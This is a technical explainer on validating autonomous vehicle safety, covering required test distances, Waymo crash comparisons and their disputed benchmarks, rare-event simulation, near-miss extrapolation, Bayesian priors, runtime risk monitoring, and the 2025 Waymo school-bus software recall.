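A fleet of road vehicles drives far enough for an assessor to compare predicted crashes with real ones, a check that the models of AI misuse lacked. The shuttle team's model predicted one collision with a pedestrian every 13 months, so a few years of driving would show whether that figure is roughly right. Checking predictions of rarer and more serious events can take longer than the fleet will be in use.

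### How far a fleet must drive

If harmful events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability that a fleet drives *d* kilometres without one is

P(no event) = e^(−λd)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the fleet has to drive so far without an event that a fleet with a rate of λ would manage this only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λd) to 0.05 gives the minimum distance:

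d = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

| Claim | Distance without such an event | Time for the 50 shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| At most one injury crash per million km | 3 million km | 20 months |
| At most one serious-injury crash per 10 million km | 30 million km | 16 years |
| At most one death per 100 million km | 300 million km | 164 years |

A single death during the driving would raise the last distance to about 474 million km, or 260 years. The calculation also assumes that kilometres driven before a software update still count after it, which is doubtful over 20 months and not credible over 164 years.

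*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they match this rate, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

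Showing that the cars are *better* than human drivers usually takes much longer. If human drivers have a rate of λ₀ and the cars have a lower rate of λ, the distance is approximately

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The two numbers in the numerator stand for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For cars that cause 20% fewer deaths, the formula gives 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the test fleet. For a 5% improvement it gives 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Detecting a 20% improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles, or about seven years for the test fleet, and they considered that impractical too.

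### What the largest fleet has shown

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated for fatalities. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

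| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The data are sufficient to assess injuries and airbag deployments. They also show a large reduction in serious injuries, though the 95% estimate depends on three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and two more such reports would lower the estimate to 91%.

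Waymo says it has not driven far enough to assess deaths alone, and it does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would be only just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the fleet had a lower death rate than human drivers.

Waymo's researchers had published the same kind of comparison in peer-reviewed journals, first at 7.1 million miles and then at 56.7 million. The later study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That pattern continues in the current data, which include 15 intersection crashes with injuries against 404 expected, but 88 front-to-rear crashes against 169 expected.

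The most useful independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The researchers read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. With so few crashes, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 59% to 75% for that reduction.

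Results differ widely by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two results cover different years and outcomes, so both could be right. If people in San Francisco rarely report minor crashes to the police, counting all police-reported crashes will make human drivers there look safer than counting only injury crashes.

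None of this applies to another company's cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless operation in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo's crash rate was slightly lower than the human rate, while Cruise's was significantly higher. IIHS could not calculate rates for other operators because they do not publish their driverless mileage. The shuttle operator would have to build its own record. At Waymo's average benchmark, human drivers would have about four injury crashes over the distance the shuttles drive in a year. A year without an injury crash would be good evidence that the shuttles do better, but if there were one, the evidence would fall just short of 95% confidence.

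### Disputes over the human benchmark

Critics consider average human drivers too easy to beat because they include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its headline. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In simulation, it does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. By a rough calculation, if removing the worst drivers halved the human injury-crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than that reduced rate.

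Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

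Another objection concerns crashes that never reach the police. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. This estimate has no precise interval and may vary between cities. But without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries include no such correction, which probably makes them conservative.

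Robotaxis also drive without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless vehicles in the federal crash reports had no passengers. In one sample of more severe crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless vehicles raised their share to 44%, so empty seats accounted for about 42% of the gap. Because the comparison includes only crashes that happened, it doesn't show how much of Waymo's lower injury rate comes from empty seats. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, even though its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a strong defense of the overall result, but it doesn't show how much empty seats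 affect the injury rate.

Crash risk also depends on where and when a car drives. Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive, which is one reason the benchmark for San Francisco is over three times as high as the one for Phoenix. It does not adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Its cities also get little snow, so neither the Waymo data nor the human data cover driving in snow.

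Using towing as a sign of severity in crash reports would make driverless crashes look worse than they are, because operators tow cars that cannot resume driving by themselves even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow truck and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did.

### Simulating rare events

A simulator can run through far more encounters than a fleet. Suppose the shuttle team wants the probability that an encounter with a pedestrian ends in a collision, and the true value in the simulator is one in a million. With *n* ordinary runs, the team divides the number of collisions by *n*. The typical relative error is about

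1 / √(np)

where *p* is the probability. To bring this down to 10%, the team needs 100 million runs, which would include about 100 collisions. At one minute per run, a single computer would take 190 years.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions common and then corrects for having done so. The team draws conditions *x* from an altered distribution *q* in place of the realistic distribution *p*, and gives each collision a weight equal to the ratio of the two:

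estimate = (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in a collision

For example, a collision might happen only if a pedestrian steps out suddenly and the camera misses her, each with a realistic probability of 1 in 1,000. The team raises both probabilities to 1 in 2, so a quarter of the runs end in a collision. Each collision gets a weight of (0.001 / 0.5)² = 0.000004. The estimated collision probability is a quarter of that, or one in a million, which is correct. About 300 runs are now enough for a 10% error.

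The method depends on knowing where the danger is. Suppose a crash can also happen when a child runs out from behind a van, with a probability of one in a million, and the team has not made this event more frequent. The true risk is then two in a million, but 300 runs will almost certainly miss the child, and the estimate will stay at one in a million with a misleadingly small estimated error. If the child did appear in one run, that collision could have a weight of about 4, because the other conditions were ordinary. The estimate would jump to more than 1 in 100, thousands of times too high. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a remedy, which is to mix several altered distributions so that together they cover every likely route to a failure. The team must first find those routes, for instance with the search methods it uses to discover new kinds of failure.

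Traffic adds another difficulty, because a simulated drive contains thousands of small decisions by other road users. If the simulator alters all of them, the weight becomes a product of thousands of ratios and varies widely from run to run. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this by training the surrounding vehicles to drive normally almost all the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre only at critical moments. An unaltered decision has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the weight unchanged.

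Training such vehicles is hard because crashes are rare and the algorithm can learn nothing from most of a drive. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, then tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated traffic. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than one with ordinary traffic, so 1,000 to 100,000 runs could replace 100 million.

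Feng and colleagues describe the result as unbiased, meaning it agrees with what ordinary sampling would give in the same traffic model. The model itself could still differ from real traffic. Because the other vehicles were virtual, the track tests examined the car's decisions more than its perception.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds on the same idea. It also removes uncritical states, starts its training from critical situations, and adapts the test environment by optimising how it combines several components. Adapting the environment matters because two vehicles may have different weaknesses, and an environment designed around one vehicle can waste runs on the other.

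### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, and extreme value theory uses them to estimate how often a collision will happen. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both kept their speed and direction. The team chooses a threshold *u*, such as 1.5 seconds, and records how far below it each near miss falls. If the threshold is strict enough, these shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. A collision is a shortfall of the full 1.5 seconds, so

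collisions per year = N × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here *N* is the number of near misses per year, σ describes the size of a typical shortfall, and ξ describes how quickly extreme shortfalls become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes N × e^(−u/σ).

With 2,000 near misses a year and a σ of 0.25 seconds, small changes in ξ have enormous effects:

| ξ | Estimated collisions per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 |
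| 0 | 5 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, the distribution ends 0.25 seconds before a collision, so the formula gives collisions a probability of zero. The team must estimate ξ from the same near misses, with a standard error of about 1/√n when ξ is close to 0. After 100 near misses, or 18 days, the error is 0.1, and the team cannot distinguish 18 collisions a year from one every five years. After a full year, the error is about 0.02, which narrows the range to three to seven collisions a year, not counting the uncertainty in σ.

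More data will not help if collisions and near misses have different causes. Most of the shuttles' near misses will probably involve a pedestrian whom the software detected but braked for slightly late. In the low-sun example, the software never brakes. Because such a collision is not an extreme case of late braking, a year of data on late braking contains no information about it. The team can therefore use the method for conflicts that the software detects, but needs another one for people it misses.

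### When the simulator is wrong

The error in a simulated estimate has two parts:

estimate − real risk = (estimate − simulator's risk) + (simulator's risk − real risk)

Importance sampling and faster computers reduce sampling error but not the error in the simulator itself. If the simulator's collision probability is one in a million and the real one is three in a million, more runs will bring the estimate closer to one in a million.

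Small errors in the simulator multiply. If it understates the frequency of people stepping out, the camera's miss rate and the chance of a late reaction by 30% each, its estimate will be 0.7³, or about a third, of the real risk. Other errors can change whether the shuttle hits someone. From 30 km/h, a shuttle that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 5 m, but one that manages only 5 m/s² on a wet road needs 7 m. If a person is 6 m away when braking begins on a wet road, a simulator that assumes a dry road will show a safe stop every time, even though the real shuttle would hit the person.

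The team can partly check the simulator against the fleet's records. If it reproduces the recorded frequency of hard braking and distribution of distances to pedestrians, its traffic and brake models are at least plausible. The team can also replay recorded encounters in the simulator and see whether the simulated shuttle brakes when the real one did. These checks work best for common events, and the simulator may still be inaccurate for the rare ones that cause most of the harm.

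Road data and simulation can also fill each other's gaps. During testing, trained operators take over before many potential collisions, so the crash record understates how often the software would crash on its own. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operators had not intervened, and counted the simulated collisions along with the real ones. The result depends on how the simulator models the other driver's response. The mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not of severe ones, which are much rarer.

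Waymo similarly reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. Such a study can show which human errors the software would avoid, but not which deaths only automation would cause, because records of human crashes don't include them. It would miss an error like that of the Cruise taxi, which pulled over with a woman underneath it.

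A team can also combine both sources in one estimate by treating the simulation as if it were extra driving:

combined rate = (simulated events + real events) / (simulated distance credited + real distance)

Suppose the simulator predicts one injury crash per million km, and the shuttles have four in their first 1.8 million km. If the team gives the simulator's prediction the same weight as 2 million km of real driving, the combined rate is (2 + 4) / (2 + 1.8), or about 1.6 per million km. If the team gives it the weight of 20 million km, the combined rate is about 1.1, and the four real crashes hardly change the prediction. The weight should therefore depend on how well the simulator has predicted events on the road, not on how many kilometres it has simulated.

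### Starting from prior confidence

Kalra and Paddock calculate as if nobody knew anything about a vehicle before it started driving. In practice, the manufacturer has already analysed the design and tested the parts. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, proposes asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that people could justify beforehand. Its writer also co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock.

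Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible death rate, which no shuttle team could honestly provide. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, for example "we are 90% confident that the rate is at most one death per billion km". It then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate in that statement and λ the higher rate that the team wants to rule out, then after *d* km without a death,

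P(rate ≤ λ) ≥ θe^(−εd) / (θe^(−εd) + (1 − θ)e^(−λd))

The least favourable case assigns all of the team's confidence to exactly ε and all of its doubt to just above λ, where an unsafe fleet is most likely to go a long time without a death. The distances below are for 95% confidence that the shuttles cause at most one death per 100 million km.

| Prior confidence in one death per billion km or fewer | Distance without a death | Time for the 50 shuttles |
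|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million km | 179 years |
| 80% | 173 million km | 95 years |
| 90% | 83 million km | 45 years |

A team that starts with 95% confidence needs no driving, so the result depends heavily on the prior. Conservative mathematics cannot correct an overconfident prior, and starting with even 90% confidence in such a low rate would itself need strong evidence. According to the mailing-list post, strong claims are still hard to prove this way.

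A single death can also remove the guarantee. Suppose the team starts with 90% confidence, and the first death comes just as the fleet reaches 83 million km. The guaranteed confidence then falls from 95% to zero, because the least favourable distribution now puts the initial 90% at a death rate of zero, which the death has ruled out. The team can prevent a fall to zero by also stating the lowest rate it considers possible, but this helps only a little. With a minimum of one death per 100 billion km, the guaranteed confidence would still fall to about 2%.

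## Reassessing risk during operation and after changes

The shuttle team estimated a probability of 0.00025 that both sensors miss a pedestrian, averaged over the year's weather. The probability is 0.000001 in clear air but 0.005 in fog, which is 5,000 times as high. A fixed speed limit based on fog would slow the shuttles needlessly 95% of the time, and one based on the average would be too fast for fog. With runtime risk assessment, the system continually re-estimates the risk as it operates and adjusts its behaviour to match.

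### Limits of planning for the worst case

Standard practice is to rate a hazard by the worst situation in which it can occur. *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025) gives the example of a cruise control that accelerates by itself. This hazard is ASIL C near a city crossing and ASIL B on a highway, so engineers have to build the function to ASIL C. That makes sense for hardware, which stays the same wherever the car goes, but driving behaviour can change from one street to the next.

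Trapp, who heads an institute of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, also compares a braking distance of 24.1 m, which assumes comfortable braking, with one of 9.6 m, which assumes the hardest braking physically possible. The figures match a stop from 50 km/h at decelerations of 4 and 10 m/s². A vehicle that relied on the shorter distance could drive much closer to others, but few cars can brake at 10 m/s² even on a dry road. At 5 m/s² on a wet road, the same stop takes 19 m. The vehicle can therefore safely drive closer only if it knows the state of the road.

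Fixed safety rules can also fail to keep a vehicle safe. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) gives two examples. In the first, an automated car follows another at the prescribed distance, but the car in front swerves around a broken-down truck at the last moment, leaving the automated car too little room to stop. In the second, an off-road vehicle brakes for an obstacle on a steep slope and starts to slide, when hitting the obstacle might have been safer.

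A worst-case assessment also covers only the worst case that somebody thought of before release. Feth (2020) argues in *Dynamic Behavior Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems* that engineers cannot analyse all of an autonomous system's possible behaviour during development, because it will meet some situations they did not foresee.

### Observe, estimate, compute, choose

Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, describe a loop that runs for as long as the system operates. For a shuttle, it would work like this:

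1. The shuttle collects data about its surroundings, such as visibility and nearby people, and about itself, such as a dirty lens.
2. Its software estimates what situation it is in and how well it can currently see, steer and brake.
3. The software computes the risk of each available action, such as driving on, slowing down or stopping.
4. It chooses the most useful action whose risk is acceptable, and the loop starts again.

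Schneider and colleagues assess the situation and the system's abilities separately, because the same fault can be serious in one place and harmless in another. A shuttle with a broken camera should not drive past a school, but it may be able to drive slowly to the depot along an empty service road.

The architecture described in the paper assesses abilities using certificates with conditions attached, which experts check before release. A certificate for the shuttles might allow 30 km/h if both sensors work and visibility exceeds 100 m, and 15 km/h if only one sensor works. The shuttle then only has to check which conditions hold. The architecture uses Bayesian networks to assess the situation and keeps a simple fallback, such as an emergency brake, in case the more sophisticated estimates are wrong. The paper reports no tests of the whole loop.

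An autonomous system's estimate of its situation can matter even when detection works. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 27 km/h to below 10 km/h before the impact (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the SUV hid her completely, no sensor on the car could have detected her earlier, but the time of day, the school, the crossing guard and the other children nearby were all reasons to expect a child. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

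People still decide how much risk is acceptable. In Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), Trapp writes that "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow". His example is a small passenger vehicle much like the shuttles. Above 5 km/h, it stops when pedestrians come too close. That rule would leave it stuck in a crowd, so from a standstill it follows a second rule and edges forward while checking that people notice it and move aside. The vehicle switches between the rules, but engineers have judged both beforehand.

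### Updating the fog estimate

Suppose each shuttle has a fog alarm that sounds in 90% of foggy moments and 10% of clear ones. Fog is present 5% of the time, so when the alarm sounds,

P(fog | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

P(both miss | alarm) ≈ 0.32 × 0.005 + 0.68 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0016

When the alarm sounds, the probability of fog rises from 5% to 32%, and the probability that both sensors miss a pedestrian rises from 0.00025 to about 0.0016. Fog is still less likely than clear air, because clear air is so common that a 10% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. While the alarm is silent, the probability of fog falls to 0.6%, and the probability that both sensors miss a pedestrian falls to about 0.00003.

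If the shuttles slow down whenever the alarm sounds, they will drive slowly 14% of the time, and they will already be going slowly in about 90% of the cases where both sensors miss someone. Driving slowly all the time would cover the other 10%, but it would slow the service much more.

More evidence helps only if it is independent. If a roadside visibility sensor with the same accuracy also reported fog, the probability would rise to 81%. If the shuttle's own alarm sounded again a second later, the estimate should barely change, because anything that caused a false alarm the first time would probably still be there.

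### ReSonAte

A bow-tie diagram places one critical event in the middle. Threats that can cause it are on the left, consequences are on the right, and the barriers that might stop the sequence are in between. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, make the strength of each barrier depend on live evidence, such as rainfall or a blurred camera. If the current state *s* is known and the barriers fail independently in that state,

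collision rate = threat rate × P(barrier 1 fails | s) × P(barrier 2 fails | s) × …

For the shuttles, the threat is a pedestrian stepping out, which happens 100 times a day. The barriers are the camera, the lidar and the pedestrian's own ability to get clear, which fails one time in ten. In constant fog, the expected rate is 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 collisions a day, or one every 20 days. In clear air, it is one every 270 years, not counting brake failures.

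Hartsell and colleagues tested the method on a car in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network drove the car using three cameras, and a separate emergency brake used radar. Monitors checked the cameras for blur, blocked lenses and unfamiliar images. The researchers first ran 300 simulations to learn how these problems affected the network's ability to slow down for another vehicle. They then compared estimated with actual collisions in about 600 runs with different weather, brightness and camera faults.

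The estimated rate rose and fell with the number of crashes, but estimates above one crash per minute were too high. The car crashed 0.83 times a minute on average, so the results may not carry over to vehicles that rarely crash. The live estimates fitted the outcomes better than a fixed rate equal to the true average, with a log-likelihood 30.9 higher over 608 runs. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but the live estimates made the outcome of a typical run only about 5% more probable than the fixed rate did. They are therefore better at showing which conditions are dangerous than at predicting whether a particular run will end in a crash.

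The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors increased the time for one processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. A shuttle travelling at 30 km/h covers 1.6 m in the added time. Fog usually develops more slowly than this, so the monitors could run less often than the braking software, provided that braking never has to wait for them.

A second test used a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline around obstacles. When one thruster lost power, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues were still checking these estimates against large numbers of simulated runs.

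ReSonAte's published formula can miscalculate risk when the current state is uncertain. It averages over the possible states for the barriers before the critical event, does the same separately for those after it, and multiplies the two results. If the camera came before the event and the lidar after it, the formula would put the probability of a double miss after the fog alarm at 0.00055, about a third of the correct 0.0016. This is the same mistake as multiplying the two sensors' average miss rates. The car tests avoided it because the program received the exact weather from the simulator. A shuttle would have to calculate the whole chain separately for fog and for clear air, then average the results.

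### Choosing a measure of risk for ships

Supervisory risk control applies the same idea to ships and other autonomous systems by connecting a risk model to the software that plans the route or mission. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, built a planner of this kind for autonomous ships. It tries many short route segments and uses a Bayesian network to estimate, at points along each one, how likely a collision or a grounding is and how severe it would be. It turns each hazard into a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores:

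r = 1 − (1 − r_collision) × (1 − r_grounding)

With scores of 0.2 and 0.1, for example, the combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

*Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (2026) balances the probability of hazards against path length. A planner that relied on this balance alone could accept a very dangerous stretch if the detour were long enough. Gezer and colleagues also weigh risk against distance, but their planner rejects any segment whose score exceeds a fixed limit at any sampled point.

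The researchers tested the planner in a simulated harbour entry. The search needs many risk calculations, so they worked out how fast each must be for the ship to replan in time. If the ship has 10 seconds and the search needs 5,000 calculations, each can take at most 2 milliseconds. The measured times for a single round of planning stayed within the predicted limits. This shows that the planner can be fast enough, but not that its risk scores are accurate.

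The score also loses some of the information from the Bayesian network. A 1% chance of losing the ship gets the same score as a 10% chance of damage a tenth as bad. Kaplan and Garrick criticized multiplying probability by severity for this reason. The formula for combining hazards also assumes they are independent, although bad weather can make two hazards more likely at once.

In *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Utne (2025) says that a better risk measure should cover place and time, immediate and long-term risk, and uncertainty, and that people supervising the system should have risk information they can use. According to Gezer and colleagues, Utne's review leaves the choice of measure open, and another study found that different measures lead to different decisions.

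Suppose a shuttle in fog can either creep forward for three minutes to get out of it, at a risk of 2 units a minute, or stop in its lane and wait 20 minutes for help, at a risk of 1 unit a minute. Stopping has the lower immediate risk, but creeping forward has the lower total risk, at 6 units against 20.

### When a monitor shares the blind spot

The fog alarm misses 10% of foggy moments. If these are no more dangerous than other foggy moments, a silent alarm is evidence of lower risk. But the alarm may analyse the same camera image that the shuttle uses to find pedestrians. If street lamps make some fog look like a bright, clear background in that image, the alarm will stay silent when the camera is least reliable.

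Suppose both sensors miss 4% of pedestrians in the foggy moments that the alarm fails to detect, while the average for all fog remains 0.5%. The true probability of a double miss while the alarm is silent is then about 0.00023, almost the same as with no alarm. The runtime model's estimate would still be 0.00003. The shuttle would drive at full speed in about 80% of the cases where both sensors miss someone, and the low estimate might lead the operator to raise the speed limit.

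A fault that no monitor is designed to detect would leave ReSonAte's risk estimate unchanged. The tests could not reveal this problem because the researchers varied rain, brightness, blur and blocked lenses, which are mostly conditions they had built the monitors or the risk model to handle.

A system can look for unexpected problems by detecting unfamiliar input. ReSonAte uses a neural network that compresses each camera image and then reconstructs it. The network learned from 6,000 images of clear and rainy scenes, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the current image is unlike them. It detected unusually bright scenes with an F1 score of 98%, which combines the share of bright scenes it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

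Unfamiliar input does not reliably indicate danger. A person in a carnival costume may look strange but still be easy to recognise as a person, while a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall may look like thousands of training images of empty streets. Schneider and colleagues also warn that neural networks' estimated uncertainty is often so high that a system would react too frequently. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of images and the camera takes ten a second, the shuttle gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Combining evidence from several images reduces false alarms but delays the response.

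Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering Situation-aware Autonomy and Safety for Off-Highway Machinery in Unpredictable Terrain* suggests checking the software's predictions against what happens next. If the software predicts that a person will be in view and the person disappears, something may be wrong. This check would help with the pedestrian trapped under a shuttle, who had been visible to the camera a moment earlier, but not with someone the software never detected, because it would have made no prediction about that person.

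The best protection is a check that fails for different reasons than the system it checks. For fog, the shuttle could use a roadside visibility sensor or a warning from another vehicle. The team should test whether the alarm and the pedestrian detection fail together, because separate accuracy figures cannot show this.

### What to reassess after a change

Runtime assessment can respond to conditions that its model includes, but the model can become outdated. Suppose the shuttles start serving a riverside district where fog is present 15% of the time. When the alarm sounds there, the probability of fog is 61%, but a model that still assumes 5% fog will give 32%. It will underestimate the probability of a double miss by about half.

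Different changes affect different parts of an assessment.

| Change | Evidence that often remains valid | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New braking rule | sensor tests, weather records | every situation in which the rule can start or prevent braking |
| Retrained camera network | brake and lidar tests | miss rates in each condition, including those the retraining was not meant to affect |
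| New district | hardware tests | maps, weather, traffic, mobile coverage and the assistants' workload |
| Gradual change in the surroundings | tests of the vehicle itself | how often dangerous situations occur |

Retraining can increase risk even if it improves average performance. Suppose it reduces the camera's miss rate in clear air from 0.1% to 0.02% but increases the rate in fog from 10% to 11%. The camera now misses about 4% fewer pedestrians overall. But double misses happen almost entirely in fog, so they become about 10% more common.

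To decide what to reassess, the team could follow these steps:

1. Describe how behaviour may change, including changes nobody intended.
2. List every function that uses the altered output, and trace its effects to the commands in the STPA tables.
3. Identify the assumptions and test results that depend on those functions.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same recordings and simulations, and review the cases where they decide differently.
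5. Release the new version to a few vehicles first, with limits that trigger a return to the old version.
6. Update the assessment and the runtime model, even if the tests found no problem.

The second step takes the most work in a large system, and the team can easily stop too early. A function may become dangerous after an update even if its own code has not changed.

### Indicators of a broken assumption

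A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit that shows whether an assumption in the assessment still holds. The shuttle team could use these:

| Assumption | Indicator | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians step out 100 times a day | daily count from recordings | the weekly average exceeds 115 |
| Fog is present 5% of the time | share of driving time with the alarm on, normally 14% | the share exceeds 20% in a month |
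| The camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in clear air | pedestrians that only the lidar detects | there are more than 2 in 1,000 |
| Each shuttle requests help once an hour | requests per shuttle per hour | there are more than 1.5, well before the assistants' limit of 2.4 |

These indicators can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the shuttles fail to yield at crossings twice a week on average, and after an update they do so seven times in one week. If nothing had changed, a week with at least seven failures would happen by chance only about once in 220 weeks, so the team should investigate. But if the team monitors 50 such indicators with equally rare false alarms, it will see a false alarm about once a month. It therefore has to set alarm limits that trigger no more alarms than its staff can investigate.

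The indicators also have the same gaps as the fleet's own records. Complaints, police reports and cameras outside the fleet can fill some of them.

### How far old evidence counts

The shuttle fleet must drive 3 million km without an injury crash, which takes 20 months, to support the claim of at most one such crash per million km with 95% confidence. Trapp gives 10 to 14 days as the cycle time in the automotive industry. With an update every two weeks, the fleet would drive only 70,000 km on each software version.

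The team could give part of the old distance credit after each update. If the share that still counts is *w* and each version drives *d* km, the credited distance eventually levels off at

D = d / (1 − w)

With a *w* of 0.9, the fleet never has credit for more than 700,000 km, which supports the claim with only 50% confidence. To keep 3 million km of credit, each update would have to preserve almost 98% of the earlier evidence. No measurement can give the exact value of *w*, so the result depends on judgement.

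A single percentage can also be misleading, because an update may leave most of the shuttle's behaviour unchanged but completely change how it reacts to one kind of vehicle. It is better to decide separately for each claim how much the earlier evidence still counts. After a change to the camera software, tests of the brake hardware may count in full, while the camera's old miss rates count for little until the team repeats the camera tests.

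Trapp suggests collecting evidence for the next release in "shadow mode", where the new software runs in the vehicle and makes decisions but the current version keeps control. This shows where the two versions disagree on real streets, but not what would have happened if the new version had been driving, so the team still needs simulation and a gradual release.

### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. After the update, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too soon.

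Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and these had not caused this behaviour before. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved on. As in the Cruise collision, a manoeuvre meant to avoid blocking traffic took priority over staying still. An assessment limited to the accuracy of the new predictions could easily have missed the problem.

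Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the company deployed the release widely. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

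Crash statistics would not have revealed that Waymo's vehicles were illegally passing stopped buses. NHTSA estimated that Waymo drove about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in about seven weeks works out to roughly one per 1.2 million miles, and nobody was hurt. The rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus is a much more sensitive indicator.

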